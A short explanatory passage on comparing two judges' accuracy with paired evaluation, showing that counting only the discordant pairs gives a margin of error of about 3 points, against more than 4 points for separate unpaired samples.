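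To compare two judges, a researcher should give both the same pairs and look only at the pairs that one judge got right and the other got wrong. If these make up 20% of 1,000 independent pairs, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about 3 points. If each judge had a separate set of 1,000 pairs and accuracies were near 50%, the margin would be more than 4 points.
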